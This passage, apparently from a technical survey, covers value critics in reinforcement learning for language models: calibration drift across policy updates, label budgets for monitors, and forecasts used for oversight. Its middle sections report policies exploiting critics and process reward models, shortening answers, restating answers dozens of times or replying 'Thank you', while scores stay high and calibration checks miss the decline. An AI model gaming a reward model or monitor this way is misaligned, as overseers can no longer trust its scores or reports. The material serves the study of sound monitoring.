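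KataGo's games also suggest that different training data can help. The adversary's network, which had learned from games against KataGo, gave estimates that were less confident and changed more slowly than KataGo's. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo before and after its training on attack positions and found the largest changes in a few parts of one layer. Those parts also responded differently when moving a single stone removed the dangerous pattern. Labelled examples of a failure can therefore change how a network represents it, but Tseng's results show that the change may not extend to the next variation.

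## Calibration while the policy keeps changing

A critic can also become wrong about familiar tasks, because its forecasts apply to one version of the policy and training keeps replacing that version. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a maths problem on which two models wrote nearly the same opening but got different results. The problem was to find how close a complex number z can get to 1 + i if z − 4/z is purely imaginary. A 4-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model both derived that z lies on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2 around zero. The larger model then correctly placed 1 + i inside the circle, used the geometry and got the right answer. The smaller model failed to determine whether the point was inside, switched to trigonometry and made mistakes.

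If two models continue from the same opening, a critic that receives only that opening has to give both the same forecast, even if one usually succeeds from there and the other usually fails. The same problem can arise with a single model before and after an update.

### How far an update can move the chance of success

The total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Suppose the policy in the counting problem has a 60% chance of subtracting the overlap, and an update raises that chance to 61%. The distance between the old and new policies at that fork is 0.01, and the value of the prefix rises from 0.6 to 0.6075.

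A longer task gives small changes more chances to add up. Suppose the new policy is within a distance ε of the old one in every state, and T actions remain. Imagine running the two policies side by side with shared random numbers, arranged so that they choose the same action as often as possible. While they are in the same state, they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore produce identical attempts with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. Identical attempts have the same outcome, so the chances of success can differ only because of the remaining attempts:

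|V_new(s) − V_old(s)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the limit is about 0.39. A critic that was exactly accurate for the old policy could be off by that much for the new one, even though no action's probability changed by more than one percentage point.

If the old policy never makes a fatal mistake and the new one has a 1% chance of making one at each of 50 steps, the success rate falls from 100% to about 61%. A change this large requires a task where a single mistake can't be undone. Most tasks allow some recovery, and the effects of different changes to the policy partly cancel, so the success rate usually changes much less.

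Early forecasts can go further out of date than late ones because T counts only the actions still to come. With ten actions left, the limit is about 0.10. Once the attempt is over, the limit is zero, because the correctness of a finished answer doesn't depend on which policy produced it.

The bound is too loose to be useful for long pieces of reasoning. With 4,000 tokens left, it guarantees that the chance of success has moved by less than 0.05 only if ε is below about 0.000013. Even if PPO's clipping strictly kept every token's probability within 20% of its old value, ε could still be as large as 0.1. Developers therefore have to measure how well a critic keeps up with the changing policy.

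### A frozen critic over 300 training steps

Li and colleagues froze a trained critic and trained the policy for about 300 more steps. At intervals, they compared the critic's scores for 1,024 of the policy's latest attempts with the verifier's results. One run used the verifier's labels as the reward throughout, one used them for a random half of the attempts, and two used no labels. An attempt without a label earned a reward of 1 if the critic's score, adjusted for length, was above a cut-off. The team had fitted the adjustment and the cut-off to 512 labelled attempts by the starting policy, so that the share of attempts above the cut-off matched the true success rate.

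The critic's ranking accuracy stayed roughly stable. Its overall AUC changed by between −0.006 and +0.002 per 100 steps, and none of the four trends was statistically significant. Judging by the reported uncertainty, though, the results are also compatible with a modest decline over 300 steps, of about 0.02 in the fully labelled run and about 0.06 in one of the unlabelled runs.

The AUC clearly fell only in a less healthy run, which used the critic's continuous score as its reward. In that run, the AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.932 while the share of attempts that finished within the token limit dropped from 36% to 2%.

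The scale of the scores was less stable than their ranking. Even in the healthy runs, the best cut-off moved between 0.33 and 0.64. In the unlabelled runs, the share of attempts above the fixed cut-off was at first 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the true success rate. By step 300, the gap had grown to 4.5 to 5.4 points. In the run with labels on half the attempts, the gap was 2.6 points among the attempts the critic scored.

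For an overseer who accepts every attempt above the cut-off, a gap of 5 points is more serious than it looks. On the calibration sample, about 6% of accepted attempts were wrong. With a 5-point gap, that would rise to about 9% if the critic no longer rejected any correct attempts, and to about 14% if it rejected as many as before. Rewarding the policy for the critic's own score probably caused some of this drift, so the drift doesn't measure the effect of policy change alone.

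The fully labelled run is a cleaner test of ranking, but a mild one, because the policy had already had 700 steps of reinforcement learning when the test began and its success rate on training problems rose only from 52.2% to 55.8%. The critic also scored each attempt at its last token, where the correct value no longer depends on the policy. The test therefore shows that the critic could still recognize good attempts by the updated policy, but not that its forecasts halfway through an attempt stayed accurate. Overall AUC also mostly reflects which problems are hard, and small updates rarely change that.

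### A new token limit makes old forecasts wrong

A policy's chance of success also depends on the conditions it works under. Li and colleagues changed only the maximum length of an attempt, keeping the policy and the critic fixed. They compared this with a check that needs less compute, in which they cut attempts generated under a 12,288-token limit to the shorter length before the critic scored them. The table gives precision (the share of attempts scoring above the cut-off that were correct) and explained variance (EV).

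| Token limit | Attempts finished | Precision, real limit | Precision, cheap check | EV, real limit | EV, cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.7% | 0.21 | 0.88 | −0.49 | 0.55 |
| 2,048 | 17.9% | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 5,120 | 73.5% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 8,192 | 94.1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 12,288 | 96.7% | 0.89 | – | 0.66 | – |

At 5,120 tokens and above, the two checks agree and the critic works equally well. At 1,024 tokens, nearly four in five of the attempts the critic approves are wrong, although the easier check indicates that seven in eight are right.

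The team attributes the failure to attempts unlike any the critic had learned from. But the limit doesn't affect what the policy writes in its first 1,024 tokens, so the critic received much the same text in both checks. The more direct explanation is that the outcomes changed. A promising attempt that would succeed at 3,000 tokens fails if the system stops it at 1,024. The critic had learned to forecast success under a much longer limit, and one of the checks still used outcomes from a longer limit too. A developer who tests a monitor by replaying old logs could make the same mistake after shortening a time limit or removing a tool.

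A fresh calibration sample worked well at a less extreme limit of 4,096 tokens, where about half the attempts were unfinished. The team refitted the length adjustment and the cut-off on 512 new labelled attempts, which moved the cut-off from 0.5215 to 0.6526. Over the next 300 training steps, the share of attempts above the cut-off exceeded the true success rate by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.7 to 3.0 points in the runs at 5,120 tokens. The refit needed some judgement because the new length adjustment was too weak at first. The team had to multiply it by 1.7 before short and long attempts with the same outcome got similar scores.

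### Training the critic alongside the policy

The usual remedy in PPO is to keep training the critic on each new batch, but the critic still lags behind the policy. Suppose the policy's success rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per step on every task, and each critic update removes a tenth of the remaining error. The critic's estimates will eventually be about one point too low and will stay that way as long as the policy keeps improving at this rate.

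Continued training doesn't guarantee a useful critic. As mentioned earlier, the sign of explained variance shows whether a critic is a better baseline than the batch average, and Pan and colleagues derive this from three variances. Let P_B be the variance of the true values across the states in a batch, P_A the variance of the critic's errors, and R the variance that remains because outcomes are partly random. If the critic's errors are independent of that randomness, then

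EV = 1 − (R + P_A) / (R + P_B) = (P_B − P_A) / (P_B + R)

Explained variance is therefore negative exactly when the critic's errors vary more than the true values do.

How accurate the critic has to be depends on how much the chance of success varies between tasks. If half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 30% chance, the true values have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a critic with errors of 0.2 is still useful. If the chances are 65% and 55%, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the same critic is less accurate than predicting the 60% average for every task.

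Explained Variance Policy Optimization (EVPO) uses this rule during training. For each task, it computes the explained variance over a batch of attempts. If the result is positive, it uses the critic as the baseline, and otherwise it uses the average. The table shows the best success rate each method reached on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), FrozenLake (a grid game with slippery ice), the WebShop shopping task and competition maths.

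| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, always uses the critic | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO, never uses a critic | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

Critics needed time to become useful. On Sokoban, explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 steps. Using the batch average for the first 50 steps improved training, as did training the critic alone for 200 steps before the policy started learning.

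A critic can get worse after improving. On FrozenLake, EVPO used the critic less often from about step 80, when the policy also stopped improving. An overseer who had checked the critic at step 70 and trusted it from then on would have missed this.

Developers could easily use explained variance as an alarm, because it can be calculated from scores and outcomes that training already produces. But, as with Forecaster C, it ignores a constant offset, which is the kind of error a critic has when it lags behind a steadily improving policy. A monitor therefore also needs to compare the average forecast with the average result. EVPO's fallback is also of limited use to an overseer, because an average success rate doesn't show which attempt is failing.

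### Refitting a robot's forecaster between rounds

When attempts are slow and expensive, developers may prefer to update the forecaster in rounds. Wu and colleagues did this on a real robot arm with eVTA₀, their model of a robot's chance of success. The arm had to move a carrot from a moving conveyor to a plate in one task and stack one shuttlecock on another in the second.

They trained eVTA₀ on 50 attempts by the starting policy and used its forecasts as rewards to improve the policy. They then collected 50 attempts by the improved policy, updated eVTA₀ on them and improved the policy again. For comparison, they trained a separate eVTA₀ once on all 100 attempts, kept it fixed and used it to improve the starting policy with the same total amount of training. The unfamiliar conditions in the table include new object positions, angles and colours.

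| Policy | Carrot, all trials | Carrot, unfamiliar | Shuttlecock, all trials | Shuttlecock, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32 of 50 | 8 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 9 of 20 |
| Evolving eVTA₀, round 1 | 35 of 50 | 10 of 25 | 38 of 50 | 12 of 20 |
| Evolving eVTA₀, round 2 | 42 of 50 | 17 of 25 | 43 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Fixed eVTA₀ | 36 of 50 | 12 of 25 | 39 of 50 | 13 of 20 |

The evolving version did better on both tasks, but the evidence is modest. Across both tasks, it succeeded in 85 of 100 trials and the fixed version in 75, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. The policy also learned in two stages with one version and in one stage with the other, which could explain some of the gain.

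These results measure the policy's success rather than the accuracy of the forecasts, which is the larger gap for monitoring. A more recently updated forecaster may give better rewards without better probabilities. Fifty attempts are also too few to check calibration, because a success rate near 64% then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

### Giving the value model the policy's record

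Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining the value model by giving it evidence about the current policy as input. Their model, V₀, receives a new question along with 256 earlier questions and whether the policy answered each one correctly. A language model converts every question into a list of numbers, and a small trained network picks out the features that help predict success. A third network, TabPFN, pretrained to make predictions from small tables, then estimates the policy's chance of answering the new question correctly. When the policy changes, Zhang and colleagues replace the 256 results and leave V₀'s weights unchanged.

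Because some policies are much stronger than others, V₀ could lower its training loss by learning to recognize strong policies and ignoring the question. The team therefore added a loss that compares pairs of questions attempted by the same policy, one successfully and one not. Any bonus for a strong policy raises both scores equally, so it cancels out.

The experiment compared V₀ with a standard critic that kept training at every step, using three policies that were learning mathematics. The table gives results on questions that neither model had seen in training. "Version accuracy" is how often a model correctly predicted which of two versions of a policy would do better on the same question.

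| Policy | AUC, critic | AUC, V₀ | Version accuracy, critic | Version accuracy, V₀ | Squared error, critic | Squared error, V₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.560 | 0.710 | 0.467 | 0.895 | 0.267 | 0.139 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.512 | 0.689 | 0.304 | 0.804 | 0.474 | 0.138 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.527 | 0.693 | 0.507 | 0.840 | 0.583 | 0.165 |

The critic did badly despite constant updates. Its squared error was above 0.25 for all three policies, whereas always predicting 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25. When the test allowed questions from earlier in training, the critic's AUC was between 0.830 and 0.898, so much of its apparent skill came from memorizing questions. A developer who checks a critic only on recurring training questions could greatly overestimate how well it tracks the policy.

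A model can score well on version accuracy just by identifying which version is stronger overall, so V₀'s high score is limited evidence that it can tell questions apart. Its AUC of about 0.7 measures that ability better, and is useful but not high. On the easier test, a new critic trained from scratch at every step had a version accuracy of 0.792 to 0.876, well above the continually trained critic's 0.547 to 0.675, but its AUC was lower, at 0.701 to 0.757.

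V₀ forecasts only from the initial question, and it also needs a sizeable record of the policy's past results. In a separate test, its AUC rose from 0.538 with 32 past results to 0.589 with 128, 0.705 with 256 and 0.733 with 512. These results must come from the current policy, so V₀ avoids retraining but still needs fresh labels.

### How many fresh outcomes a monitor needs

A monitor that stays in use across model updates needs labelled outcomes from each new version, collected under the conditions in which that version will run. The number of outcomes needed depends on what the overseer wants to check. The counts below come from standard sampling formulas and assume that each labelled attempt is at a different task.

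| What the overseer wants to check | Labelled attempts |
|---|---|
| Whether the average forecast is off by 5 points | About 400 |
| The success rate of jobs rated above 0.85, to within 4 points | About 320 from that group |
| Whether fewer than 1% of accepted jobs fail | About 300 accepted jobs, with no failures |

With 400 labels, a 5-point gap equals two standard errors when success is about as likely as failure. If the real gap were that size, the measured gap would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, and the overseer would need about 800 labels to detect it 80% of the time. Comparing each outcome with its own forecast reduces the number of labels needed, because a good forecast already explains some of the variation. With a Brier score of 0.15, 240 labels compared this way are as informative as 400 outcomes on their own.

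Repeated attempts at one task add less information about average calibration than attempts at different tasks, since they often have the same result. But they are the only way to check whether the monitor still distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Even with eight attempts per problem, only 46 of the 128 problems in the earlier test by Li and colleagues could be used for this check. To check both properties, an overseer should label single attempts at many tasks and several attempts at each task in a smaller set.

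The sample also has to include jobs that the monitor would have stopped. If the overseer stops every job that has a low forecast, nobody learns whether those jobs would have succeeded, and the monitor could become far too pessimistic about a policy that has improved without anyone noticing. Where it is safe, the overseer can let a random fraction of these jobs finish, or run them in a simulated environment.

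No experiment has established how often to repeat the check. In the unlabelled runs with a frozen critic, the gap grew by about 1.2 to 1.6 points per 100 steps. If that growth was steady, an overseer who could tolerate 2 points of extra drift would have needed to recalibrate roughly every 150 steps. Larger updates could cause the same drift in far fewer steps, so a sensible default is to check every new version before relying on its forecasts, and to check again whenever the token limit, tools or sampling method changes.

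The labels also help determine which repair is needed. If high scores still go with high success rates, a few hundred labels are enough to set a new cut-off or rescale the probabilities. If they don't, the critic needs retraining, which can take far more data. The critic that Li and colleagues froze had learned from 563,200 labelled attempts, about 1,100 times as many as they used to calibrate it.

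## What happens when a policy is trained against its critic

A policy can gain a lot by exploiting its critic if the critic's score decides which answers a system keeps or rewards, but it gains nothing if training uses the critic only as a baseline. Researchers have measured the effects of this exploitation since 2021, first by picking the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of attempts and later by training policies on the score.

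### Choosing from more and more answers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to judge solutions to grade-school maths problems. They called it a verifier, although it had no access to the correct answers when judging solutions. It learned from 100 sampled solutions to each training problem, labelled by whether the final answer was correct, and predicted the probability of success after every token. It therefore estimated the same quantity as a critic.

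For each test problem, a language model wrote many solutions, a verifier scored them, and the system returned the one with the highest score. With 100 solutions per problem, a 6-billion-parameter model and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the answer reduces the damage, because a single wrong solution can't outvote the rest. With 3,200 solutions, letting the top 30 or so vote worked best.

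The damage can be greater when a critic guides a solution as the policy writes it. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) had a policy write eight possible next steps for each partial solution. A value model trained to predict success from partial solutions scored all the candidates, and the system kept the best and repeated the process. They compared this search with sampling the same number of independent solutions. The table shows how many percentage points the search added to coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

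| Problems | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The value model helped when the system could finish only one solution but hurt when it could finish 32, especially on hard and unfamiliar problems. In 80% of the failed searches on this benchmark, the value model at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Coverage overstates how well independent sampling would work in practice, because a real system would still have to pick the correct solution out of the 32, but search also left fewer correct solutions to pick from.

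### Why true quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern for reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people to label the training data for smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy's answers against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

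The gold score rose at first and then fell, both when the smaller model chose the best of n answers and when PPO trained the policy on its score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. The gold score R closely followed

Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α / 2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, would lower R only from 1.25 to 1.16.

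These results also put numbers on the earlier point that selection is gentler than training. With best-of-n, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so going from 400 answers to 60,000 merely doubles it. With PPO, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. (The two scales aren't directly comparable, since PPO needs more KL divergence to get the same improvement.)

Random errors alone can't explain the fall. When errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier example with ten options, choosing higher scores always raises true quality, but by less than the scores rise. For true quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

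Larger reward models and more training data both led to higher gold scores. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's team found no explicit law for the amount of data, so developers can't use their results to work out how many labels they need. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

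### A frozen critic as the only reward

Li and colleagues ran the fullest test with an actual critic. They froze the critic of a 4-billion-parameter language model and used its score at the last token as the only reward for further training on maths. They tried the raw score, a score corrected for length, and a pass-or-fail version of the corrected score.

The raw score is biased toward short answers. Among the policy's attempts, the average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for those that reached the token limit. Most of this fall was justified, because the share of correct answers fell from 92% to 14%. But the score also fell with length among correct attempts, from 0.92 to 0.61, and among incorrect ones, from 0.37 to 0.17.

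This bias does little harm when the scores are only read, since the critic still ranks attempts well. But when the score is used as a reward, the bias rewards the policy for writing less. When the team trained a policy on the raw score, its responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average score started 0.19 above the true success rate and ended 0.70 above it. Accuracy on held-out problems had fallen by 17 percentage points by step 100 and 32 points by step 230.

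That run used an earlier policy and critic and a higher token limit than the others. A later run with the same policy, critic and limit as the main experiments failed in the same way, but less severely, with responses 35% shorter after 87 steps.

The obvious remedy is to estimate how the score changes with length among attempts with the same result, then subtract that trend. The team tried several strengths of this correction. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%. "Strength" is how much the correction varies among attempts at the same problem, relative to the score gap between correct and incorrect attempts.

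| Reward | Steps | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no correction | 87 | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| Corrected score, strength 16% | 141 | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| Corrected score, strength 34% | 220 | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| Corrected score, strength 56% | 257 | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |
| Pass-or-fail, average of three runs | 310–378 | 25.7% | 21.2% | −2% to −7% |
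| True labels | 300 | 25.0% | 21.7% | About 0% |

With the strongest continuous correction, the policy reached 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of the policy trained on true labels. It then fell to 16.2%, below where it had started.

AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, and the policy made eight attempts at each, so a single result can easily be off by 2 or 3 points. Each peak is also the best of many tests. Adjusting for this lowers the 29.2% peak to 25.7%, compared with 21.4% to 22.7% for the pass-or-fail runs, so the lead seems real. The decline also seems real, because another run with the same reward but a different way of computing advantages peaked at 28.3% and ended at 15.8%.

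The correction seems to have replaced one length bias with another. It raised the reward of the longest attempts by about 0.24 relative to the shortest, but the raw score fell with length by about 0.31 for correct attempts and only 0.20 for incorrect ones. Because the same correction applied to both, long correct attempts still earned slightly less than short correct ones, while long incorrect attempts now earned slightly more than short incorrect ones.

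Even so, accuracy rose so far that the critic must have contained useful information the policy hadn't yet learned from. The team couldn't tell how much of that rise came from better reasoning and how much from longer responses, because the correction that produced the largest gain also produced the longest responses.

### The average score looked fine throughout

An overseer who compared the average score with the true success rate would have caught the first failure, where the gap grew to 0.70. The same check would have missed the rise and fall from 29.2% to 16.2%, because the average raw score in that run stayed within 0.075 of the success rate on the training problems for all 257 steps.

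| Measure | Step 1 | Step 110 (peak) | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score minus success rate | −0.037 | −0.060 | +0.049 |
| Success rate on training problems | 43.0% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| Times a response states its answer | 1.8 | 4.1 | 67.9 |
| Responses that never end their reasoning | 25% | 36% | 91% |
| Average length in tokens | 3,812 | 4,556 | 5,107 |

One reason is that the check used training problems, on which the policy was still doing better at step 250 than at the start, while the decline appeared on held-out problems. The critic's average forecast was close to right for the attempts it scored, but it didn't reveal that the policy was getting worse on other problems. A calibration check on training problems therefore can't replace regular tests on separate problems, which would have shown the decline in any of these runs.

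Several other common warning signs barely changed. The randomness of the policy's outputs was almost the same at the peak and at the end, and only about 1% of the text was word-for-word repetition. The policy also wasn't passing the answer checker by listing many possible answers. Counting only the last answer in each response lowered the measured success rate by at most 5.1 points.

Responses did restate their answers more often as training continued. By the end, a typical response stated its answer dozens of times and never finished its reasoning. Across saved versions of the policy, restatement correlated with held-out accuracy at −0.87, compared with −0.51 for length. Restatement had already more than doubled by the peak, so Li and colleagues propose using it as the basis for a stopping rule. However, they found this pattern by examining a run that had already failed, and a different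 policy or critic might produce a different one. In the run with 16% correction strength, restatement rose only from 1.9 to 2.6.

### What a pass-or-fail reward changes

In the pass-or-fail version, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if its corrected score is above the cut-off of 0.5215 and 0 otherwise. A trick that raises the score therefore increases the reward only if it moves the score above the cut-off. Raising a score from 0.7 to 0.9 doesn't change the reward.

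Suppose a trick raises every score by a small amount δ. With a continuous reward, the average reward also rises by δ. With a pass-or-fail reward, it rises by about

δ × f(τ)

where τ is the cut-off and f(τ) is the density of attempts with scores near it. If only 1% of attempts score within 0.05 below the cut-off, a trick that adds 0.05 to every score raises the average reward by 0.01 instead of 0.05. The incentive is small here because the critic gave most correct attempts scores near 1 and most incorrect ones scores near 0. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, f(τ) would be 1 and the pass-or-fail reward would pay for the trick just as well.

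A cut-off also needs the length correction. In a run that used a fixed cut-off of 0.6 on the raw score, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about 4 points. None of the three runs that used both the cut-off and the length correction collapsed over their 310 to 378 steps.

The policies trained this way did about as well as the one trained on true labels. After 300 steps, one of the three averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for the policy trained on true labels. But the starting policy already scored 40.0%, so training on true labels had added only 1.8 points. A reward can come close to true labels in such a test without improving the policy much. A harder test would start from a weaker policy that has more to learn.

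With the pass-or-fail reward, the policy can still raise its score by getting more wrong attempts over the cut-off. The drift in the frozen critic's cut-off, described earlier, added about 4 percentage points of apparent improvement over 300 steps, while the true success rate on training problems rose by only 1 or 2 points. Most of the apparent improvement on those problems was therefore false, even in the runs counted as stable. Held-out accuracy hadn't fallen by the end of the runs, but the method doesn't guarantee the same over thousands of steps.

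### Process reward models under the same pressure

Other teams have trained policies on process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a process reward model trained on human judgements of whether each step was correct, so its scores estimate something slightly different from a critic's. When the policy's reward was the sum of these scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. Steps that planned a solution scored well, while steps that tried to carry it out risked a low score, so the policy learned to plan solutions without carrying them out.

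The team then based the reward on the lowest-scoring step, so adding high-scoring steps no longer raised it. Training on this reward eventually failed too, but the best policy before then averaged 49.3% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for training on true labels. Around training step 270, the true success rate dropped sharply while the reward model's score rose. The policy had started to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless first step can score well even when no solution follows.

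Supplying true labels for 10% of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run on a different model, training went normally for about 360 steps and then collapsed at step 365, even with the true labels. A few updates before the collapse, the policy had begun to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct.

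*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) used the same worst-step method to compare two reward models, one trained on human labels and the other trained without labels, using a language model's probabilities for where the first error in a solution was. When choosing the best of eight finished solutions, they had average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%.

With the model trained on human labels as the reward, a 7-billion-parameter maths policy collapsed in under 50 steps and a 1.5-billion-parameter one after several hundred. With the label-free model as the reward, both policies completed training with no sign of exploitation. Both rewards eventually failed on a third policy, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model. Some runs on that policy failed before training ended even with true labels for 10% of the problems.

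Gadetsky and colleagues don't fully know why the label-free model was more robust. A standard accuracy test didn't reveal the difference, which is a problem for anyone choosing a critic. Such a test mostly measures how accurately the critic scores the kinds of attempts a policy already makes, but training also depends on how it scores attempts the policy hasn't tried yet.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, using only scores from process reward models as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The paper attributes about 43% of the increase in reward to changes in style.

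One of the reward models, Skywork, estimates the probability of success at each step, which makes it very close to a critic. The policy trained on it wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. The other reward model looks for the first error, and the policy trained on it wrote very little, which left few errors to find. The problems were far too hard for such a small policy, so it rarely produced a correct solution that a reward could reinforce. Changing its style was probably the easiest way to raise its score. The result is better evidence about critics on tasks near or beyond a policy's limits than on tasks the policy can often do.

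### How far the results generalize

Li and colleagues tested only one family of models with 4 billion parameters, and only on maths. The danger clearly extends further, because true performance fell while a learned score stayed high or rose in experiments with critics, preference models and process reward models. Those experiments used policies from 1.2 to 7 billion parameters and covered general instructions as well as maths. More generally, training a policy on a monitor's output can make that output uninformative.

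The speed of the failure is much harder to predict. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with a similar gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gadetsky and colleagues found that their larger maths policy exploited the same reward model many times faster than the smaller one. Each study compared only two sizes, which isn't enough to establish a trend. Gao's team considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

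There is less reason to expect the pass-or-fail reward to stay stable in other settings. It was stable in three repeats of one set-up at the main token limit, with one critic and one starting policy, and in the run at 4,096 tokens described earlier. But all four runs depended on a critic that cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones. On a long agent task or a piece of writing, more attempts may score near the cut-off, and the policy would have a stronger incentive to push them over it.

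Experiments with larger models have so far provided better evidence for using a critic as a baseline. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports stable training of models with 1.5 billion and 30 billion parameters, on maths and on tasks graded against written criteria. The critic did not supply the reward in those runs.

The failures are also unusually easy to see in mathematics, because developers can check answers against a key and notice when accuracy falls but the critic's score does not. Developers have the most reason to use a critic as a reward when true labels are scarce or slow to arrive, but they would then have fewer held-out results to reveal a decline in accuracy.

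## Using a critic's forecast for oversight

Suppose a policy attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 50. A monitor flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes. It raises 40 real alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are real. Most alarms are false because failures are rare. If the policy failed 300 of the tasks, the same monitor would raise 240 real alarms and 70 false ones, and about 77% would be real.

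The monitor is still informative, because only 1.2% of the tasks it doesn't flag fail (10 of 865), compared with 5% of all tasks. Whether this information justifies 135 interruptions depends on how disruptive and how useful the interruptions are.

### From a forecast to a decision

Let L be the loss from a failed task, c the cost of stepping in, and r the chance that stepping in turns a failure into a success. If stepping in never spoils a task that would have succeeded, it pays whenever

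(1 − V) × r × L > c, which is the same as V < 1 − c / (rL)

With a loss of $100, a $5 human check and r = 0.8, the overseer should step in whenever the chance of success is below about 0.94. In the opening example, checking all 135 flagged tasks costs $675 and prevents 32 failures, saving $3,200. If each alarm triggered a $50 restart instead, with the same r, the same alarms would cost $6,750, which is more than the $3,200 saved.

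This rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just good ranking. It also treats r as the same for every task, which it often isn't. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed language-model agents to the same point in a household task in ALFWorld, then tried continuing, handing over to an idealized expert, and quitting. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting 48%. Some of these attempts could be rescued by the expert and others were already lost, and better calibration can't separate the two groups. Rescaling one confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions.

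The team then changed only what the predictor learned to forecast, keeping its inputs and design the same. Regret is the average utility lost compared with the best available action.

| What the predictor learned to forecast | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| Both utilities (with a different decision rule) | 0.069 |

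The second row is closest to a PPO critic, which forecasts the outcome if the policy keeps acting. An overseer also needs a forecast of the outcome if someone else takes over.

The advantage held in a more realistic test on 300 new tasks, where GPT-5.4 took over when called. A controller that learned from the outcomes of all three actions handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one that acted on predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. But a failure lowered utility as much as a success raised it, and the better controller's average utility was only 0.03 above that of quitting every task at the start. The gains were also small on two question-answering benchmarks, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer.

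Learning the value of a handover requires records of past handovers or an environment that developers can replay. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used such records in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* to train a robot's help requests on how useful earlier interventions had been. This reduced unnecessary alerts in simulation and in a study with a physical robot.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

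An overseer who can't quantify the harm of failures may still want to limit false alarms, for example to 5% of successful attempts. The overseer can use conformal prediction to choose a threshold that meets this limit, whatever the scale of the critic's outputs.

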